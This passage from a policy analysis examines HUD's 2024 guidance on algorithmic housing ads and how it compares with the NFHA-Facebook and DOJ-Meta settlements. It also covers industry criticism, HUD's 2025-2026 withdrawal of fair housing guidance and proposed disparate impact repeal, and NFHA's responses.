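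| Subject | NFHA and Facebook, 2019 | Justice Department and Meta, 2022 | HUD's advice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process for housing ads | Required | Kept | Recommended to all platforms |
| Targeting options tied to protected characteristics | Barred | Still barred | Avoid them, including combinations that act as proxies |
| Location | No ZIP codes; 15-mile minimum | No separate rule | Warns about precise locations; no minimum |
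| Finding users who resemble customers | Tool modified | Tool ended | Consider disabling such tools |
| Skewed delivery | Study it | Reduce it by gender and estimated race | Test for it; adopt less discriminatory alternatives |
| Ad prices | No term | No term | No extra charge for a nondiscriminatory audience |
| Public search of housing ads | Required | Kept | Not mentioned |

HUD's guidance went well beyond NFHA's 2019 settlement on delivery and prices. It also took a broader view of proxies than the 2022 agreement, which bars targeting options whose names describe or seem associated with a protected group. An option with a harmless name can still correlate closely with race, and HUD wanted platforms to test for that. The 2019 settlement was stronger in some respects because it was binding, set a minimum distance for location targeting, opened housing ads to public search and let NFHA test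 the platform.

None of the guidance's 45 footnotes cites NFHA. Three cite the Justice Department's case against Meta, and one of these cites the 2022 agreement to support disabling custom and mirror audiences. That agreement preserved targeting limits that it attributes to NFHA's settlement. The evidence of NFHA's influence is therefore better for the advertising guidance than for the screening guidance, although HUD had been pursuing its own case against Facebook since 2018.

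### What Rice told Congress

Rice summarized the guidance briefly and accurately. She said it dealt with the use of algorithms and AI to target and deliver ads, and she emphasized HUD's warning that practices permissible in other contexts may violate the Act when the ad is for housing. She didn't mention the lender example or HUD's advice on prices, or say whether the recommendations were strong enough.

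Rice discussed the guidance as part of a broader account of "digital redlining". NFHA had sued the real estate company Redfin in 2020 because its minimum home prices left non-White areas without service more often than White ones. Redfin settled and agreed to change the policy. Rice also cited a 2022 rule in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said digital marketers who help select customers can be held accountable under consumer finance law.

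Rice ended the passage by calling for companies across the technology field to conduct "ongoing monitoring audits" of advertising platforms. HUD had already made a similar recommendation for regular testing, but platforms were free to decline it, and Rice wanted Congress to make audits compulsory. Meta's reviewer receives limited data, which suggests that a law requiring audits would also need to specify what auditors can see.

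### Objections from the industry's lawyers

The fullest criticism came in *A Deep Dive into HUD's New Guidance on AI-Driven Targeted Advertising* (2024), a podcast by two partners at Troutman Pepper, a law firm with a consumer finance practice. Lori Sommerfield said that advertisers know little about who sees their ads, since viewers haven't applied for anything or supplied any personal information. HUD partly addressed this problem by qualifying the duty to monitor and telling advertisers to get information from the platform first. But even Meta doesn't tell advertisers how its variance system changes their bids, and HUD didn't say what an advertiser should do if no platform will disclose enough.

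Her colleague Chris Willis complained that only one platform had a variance reduction system, so advertisers couldn't get the same assurance elsewhere. HUD didn't insist on that system, but other platforms' protections may be much weaker. Google's *Housing in personalized advertising* bars targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code in the United States. But it allows targeting within a radius of one kilometer, compared with 15 miles in NFHA's settlement. According to Google's *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy*, housing advertisers can still target by household income.

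Sommerfield also expected paired testing to be very difficult. It is hard for an ordinary advertiser, but HUD addressed this recommendation to platforms, which have far more data. Imana and colleagues ran paired tests as outsiders, with ad budgets totaling about $1,440 for 36 pairs, although they needed voter records and carefully built audiences to infer race.

Willis and Sommerfield saw HUD's interest in outcomes as a major shift from intentional discrimination to disparate impact. This was less new to NFHA, whose case had included claims of adverse impact. Sommerfield also thought HUD implied a duty to show housing ads equally to every protected group. HUD did not state such a duty, but it also gave no figure for how much skew is acceptable.

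The critics' best objection concerns HUD's advice to correct algorithms that predict better for some groups than for others. Willis argued that a platform would have to consider protected characteristics to do this, which the law forbids. HUD suggested gathering more information to improve the weaker predictions, but it didn't explain how to make the correction lawfully. Meta's system offers one possible approach, because it measures race in aggregate and keeps it out of individual decisions. No court has ruled on whether that is enough, since the judge in the Meta case approved a settlement without deciding the legal question.

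Willis raised a similar problem with prices. Advertisers may reasonably pay more to reach people who have recently looked for a mortgage, even if those people are unevenly distributed across protected groups. Under the disparate impact test, a platform could try to justify the difference in price as a business necessity, but HUD's recommendation on prices doesn't mention that defense. Meta's variance system may fall short of the recommendation, since in the 2025 tests advertisers paid more per person for the more balanced audience.

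## The withdrawal of the guidance and NFHA's reaction

### From the AI order to the September memos

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had called on HUD to write the guidance, but HUD left both guidance documents in place for most of the year.

On April 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order claims the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" and can make people liable "even if everyone has an equal opportunity to succeed". HUD later repeated both phrases, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) disputes them. In July, ProPublica reported that HUD was preparing to drop seven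 major investigations. All seven relied at least partly on disparate impact, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026).

On September 16, John Gibbs, a senior official in HUD's fair housing office, instructed staff to prioritize cases with the strongest evidence of disparate treatment and deprioritize "tenuous theories of discrimination". Every case would also need a "priority memorandum", which the head of the office or a designee would review before HUD took further action, according to Beverly and Howard's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, an article for the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group.

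Few cases about algorithms would rank high under these instructions. Unless a developer used a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy, the evidence against a screening model or an ad platform is mostly statistical. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Signals Narrower Fair Housing Act Enforcement Focus* (2026), Craig Trainor, who became head of the fair housing office, told a bankers' conference in May 2026 that his office would stop pursuing "phantom discrimination", meaning cases that rest on statistics and lack proof of intent.

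HUD withdrew the advertising guidance the day after the new instructions. *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, 2025) listed nine documents that HUD was withdrawing immediately, the most recent being the advertising guidance. The others covered subjects such as assistance animals, people with limited English, criminal records, and special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. Gibbs sent the memo to HUD's staff, state and local enforcement agencies, and nonprofits with federal fair housing grants. HUD removed all nine documents from its website.

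### HUD's reasons

Gibbs gave general reasons for the withdrawal, none specific to advertising. He cited two deregulation orders from early 2025 and the principle that American law "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equality of outcomes". He also argued that agencies sometimes use guidance to bind the public without enough accountability. He wrote that some of his office's guidance may have misinterpreted the law and burdened companies without the notice and comment that a regulation requires. Even where the legal interpretation was acceptable, HUD now preferred to avoid guidance unless it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens.

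The complaint about accountability has some merit. HUD's 2024 guidance mixed legal duties with advice, so a cautious company had reason to follow all of it. But HUD could have fixed that by separating the two, without withdrawing anything.

The distinction between opportunity and outcome is less useful for housing ads. If a platform shows a rental ad mostly to White users, the skewed audience is an outcome, but a Black renter who never learns about the apartment also loses the opportunity to apply. Gibbs did not discuss this kind of case.

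A document could pass the review only if a statute called for it, its interpretation was consistent with the law, and it decreased compliance burdens, and very little guidance could meet all three criteria. HUD had written the advertising guidance in response to an executive order, so it apparently failed the first criterion however well it interpreted the Act. Gibbs did not say which criterion each document had failed. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that HUD thinks its 2024 reading of the Act was wrong, and a platform could not safely treat the withdrawal as permission to deliver ads in a discriminatory way.

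It is also unclear how much the withdrawal reduces the burden on companies. They still have to obey the Act, and a lender that would have consulted HUD's examples may now pay a lawyer to answer the same questions. But HUD had recommended a lot of testing and record-keeping, and companies that would have followed that advice may save money.

Gibbs also had to consider reliance interests, those of people who had planned around the old policy. He found none strong enough to justify keeping the documents. He reasoned that companies knew guidance was generally non-binding, and that any part that went beyond the statute was unlawful anyway. He added that, while the withdrawal was pending, HUD would "deprioritize enforcement" against companies that did not follow the guidance. This response addresses the concerns of companies better than those of renters or the advocates who had used the documents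 as benchmarks.

### The April 2026 notice

HUD published its formal notice of the withdrawal, signed by Trainor, on April 6, 2026. The notice repeats most of Gibbs's reasons but lists eight documents instead of nine. The difference is probably clerical, because Gibbs had listed two items on criminal records, dated June 10 and June 20, 2022, and the notice has a single item with the title of one and the date of the other.

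The change in the wording on enforcement matters more. Gibbs had reassured companies that did not follow the guidance. Trainor left that promise out and wrote that any conduct contrary to the text of the Act was still subject to enforcement. He added that HUD encouraged companies that might have broken the law by following the guidance to correct possible violations immediately, and that it intended to take such efforts into account when deciding whether to pursue them.

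A lender might be in this position if it had relied on HUD's 2021 statement supporting special purpose credit programs and limited one to certain racial groups. A platform that used estimates of race to even out its ad audiences might also worry, since critics of the advertising guidance had argued that considering race this way was illegal. Trainor did not mention either example. His notice also did not expressly cancel Gibbs's promise. HUD seems unlikely to pursue a platform merely because its ad audience is skewed, given the agency's other instructions to staff.

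### Whether HUD withdrew the screening guidance

In September 2025, HUD's top lawyer, David Woll, wrote in *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents* (Woll, 2025) that a further 13 documents no longer expressed his office's official legal opinion or policies, although he kept most of one of them in effect. HUD published a notice of these withdrawals on July 17, 2026. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists the same 13 titles as Woll.

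| HUD list | Documents | Advertising guidance | Screening guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair housing office memo, September 17, 2025 | 9 | Listed | Not listed |
| General Counsel memo, September 25, 2025 | 13 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Federal Register notice, April 6, 2026 | 8 | Listed | Not listed |
| Federal Register notice, July 17, 2026 | 13 | Not listed | Not listed |

NFHA nevertheless wrote in *Trump Administration's Actions That Are Worsening the Fair and Affordable Housing Crisis* (February 2026) that HUD had withdrawn guidance on housing-related technology, "such as tenant screening". A footnote to the statement lists three documents. Two concern tenant screening: a Justice Department press release from January 2023 and the legal statement the government filed in the SafeRent case the same day. The third is the advertising guidance. NFHA's statement can therefore be accurate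 even if HUD never withdrew the screening guidance. NCLC also reported that HUD had removed press releases and statements from its guidance repository that September, which would fit the first two documents.

NFHA's footnote relies on an article in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor by Lori Sommerfield and Chris Willis, the lawyers who had criticized the advertising guidance in their 2024 podcast. They reported that the memos of September 16 and 17 had both withdrawn guidance. They named three of the withdrawn documents as examples and did not mention tenant screening.

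A second NFHA statement could cause the same confusion. In its comment to HUD on February 13, 2026, NFHA wrote that on November 25, 2025, HUD had rescinded guidance applying disparate impact to "tenant screening practices." It was describing HUD's 2016 guidance on criminal records and a 2015 notice on arrest records. The date also seems wrong. Woll had disowned the 2016 guidance in September, and HUD's *Rescission of Joint Notice PIH 2015-19 / H 2015-10* (2025) withdrew the arrest notice on September 26. The November document was a letter from HUD Secretary Scott Turner about screening in federally assisted housing.

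HUD probably never withdrew the screening guidance by name, but it is unclear whether the September 16 memo covers it. According to Beverly and Howard, the memo rescinded all guidance out of line with HUD's new focus on intentional discrimination. That might include the screening guidance, much of which concerns disparate impact. But neither NFHA nor the National Apartment Association included it when they named withdrawn documents on screening. NFHA had an obvious reason to protest its loss. The landlords' group had lobbied HUD to rescind guidance based on disparate impact and would presumably have announced another success.

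Whether the screening guidance is still in effect may make little practical difference to landlords. HUD has withdrawn the earlier guidance on criminal records that the screening guidance built on. In his November letter, Turner urged public housing agencies and owners of subsidized housing to screen applicants for criminal history. HUD's staff also have instructions to give disparate impact cases low priority.

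### NFHA's response to the September memos

In a statement on September 23, less than a week after the memos, NFHA and other civil rights groups accused HUD of creating the shortage of resources it was using as an excuse. They said HUD had cut its fair housing staff, tried to eliminate funding for organizations that help victims, and then claimed it lacked the resources to pursue every complaint (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2025).

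Staffing figures support HUD's explanation about resources. In its 2026 comment, NFHA cited New York Times reporting from September 2025 that the fair housing office had lost 65 percent of its staff and that the number of fair housing lawyers had fallen from 22 to 6. HUD had issued four charges of discrimination in 2025, compared with an average of 35 in earlier years. But Gibbs had also criticized earlier enforcement as "ideological", so more staff alone would not have brought back the cases NFHA wanted.

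NFHA said much less about the withdrawal of the advertising guidance. Its February 2026 paper covers it in one sentence, in a section on data privacy and unfair algorithms. In the same section, NFHA says the revocation of Biden's AI order allows automated systems to "experiment on the people of America" without an auditing framework. That overstates the change for housing companies, since HUD's guidance had never required them to be audited.

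### The proposal to repeal the disparate impact regulation

NFHA put far more effort into defending disparate impact. In August 2025, HUD sent the White House budget office a "final rule" on the subject without first asking for public comment. NFHA organized a letter opposing it, which more than 90 groups joined, according to NLIHC. In announcing the letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) listed the elimination of biased algorithms among the doctrine's achievements. On January 14, 2026, HUD instead published a proposal to delete the three-step test from its regulations and gave the public 30 days to comment.

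HUD argued that courts should decide what disparate impact requires. It cited Trump's April order and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. HUD added that case law was still developing and that its regulation did not reflect current law.

NFHA answered that an executive order cannot change a statute, and that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. NFHA also rejected the idea that the doctrine presumes discrimination, since the three-step test puts the first burden of proof on the plaintiff.

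NFHA's most effective reply to HUD's stated reasons is its argument about *Loper Bright*. If the decision made a disparate impact regulation pointless, it would also make pointless nearly all of HUD's other regulations interpreting the Act, which HUD was keeping. *Loper Bright* also lets courts consider an agency's interpretation when it is helpful. NFHA pointed out that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under the same administration, had considered leaving disparate impact in lending to the courts but instead proposed a rule to bar such claims.

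The 2015 ruling is less of an obstacle to the repeal than NFHA suggested. HUD acknowledged the ruling in its proposal, and removing a regulation does not remove a right that comes from the statute. HUD had no such regulation before 2013, although it already used a similar test. It matters more whether HUD will still act on disparate impact complaints. NFHA noted that HUD's investigators and administrative judges take their standards for these cases from the regulation, and that under the Act HUD "shall make an investigation" of every complaint. It also quoted an article in which Turner described the proposal as a way to end HUD's use of the doctrine. His description is hard to reconcile with HUD's claim that it was simply leaving the matter to the courts.

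NFHA argued that the doctrine is particularly important for machine learning, tenant screening and risk-based pricing because these systems "often recycle discrimination". In its example of an unexamined assumption, many lenders refused to finance row houses after fraudsters in a few areas used inflated appraisals to sell them. Row houses are mostly in cities with large populations of people of color, so the rule disproportionately excluded Black borrowers. Lenders kept it even after those areas had dealt with the fraud, and dropped it only when they faced disparate impact complaints at HUD. A model trained on those lenders' decisions could learn to avoid row houses without anyone writing the rule down, and there might be no evidence of intent to discriminate.

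### What remains enforceable

The withdrawal did not change the Fair Housing Act. People can still sue within two years after a discriminatory practice occurs or ends, as HUD acknowledged in the April notice. Lower courts still have to follow the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on disparate impact. Beverly and Howard reminded landlords that HUD's announcements did not affect private lawsuits or state and local enforcement.

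State and local agencies already handle most of the government's fair housing complaints. They processed 6,758 in 2024, compared with HUD's 1,566, according to NFHA. States can also give renters more protection than the Fair Housing Act does. But HUD helps fund these agencies, and in its 2025 funding conditions it told them not to issue findings based on disparate impact. HUD also warned that agencies enforcing broader local laws could lose their certification, and with it federal funds and referrals. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia challenged the conditions in State of Illinois et al.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), arguing that HUD cannot make states abandon their own protections to receive money that Congress provided for enforcement.

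HUD placed a similar condition on grants to nonprofits. They cannot use the money to bring disparate impact claims. The condition directly affects NFHA members that receive the grants, though they can still bring such claims with other funds.

Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for HUD enforcement in cases about algorithms. NCLC noted that a HUD complaint costs less than going to court, and that plaintiffs often can't learn what a company's policies are until a lawsuit forces it to disclose them. People excluded from seeing an ad may not know they have anything to complain about. HUD can investigate without waiting for a public complaint, and its own case against Facebook led to Meta's system for reducing skew in ad delivery. Under its current priorities, HUD is unlikely to start another such case.

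Sommerfield and Willis expect disparate impact enforcement to return under a future Democratic administration. HUD could then reissue the advertising guidance much more easily than it could restore a repealed regulation.
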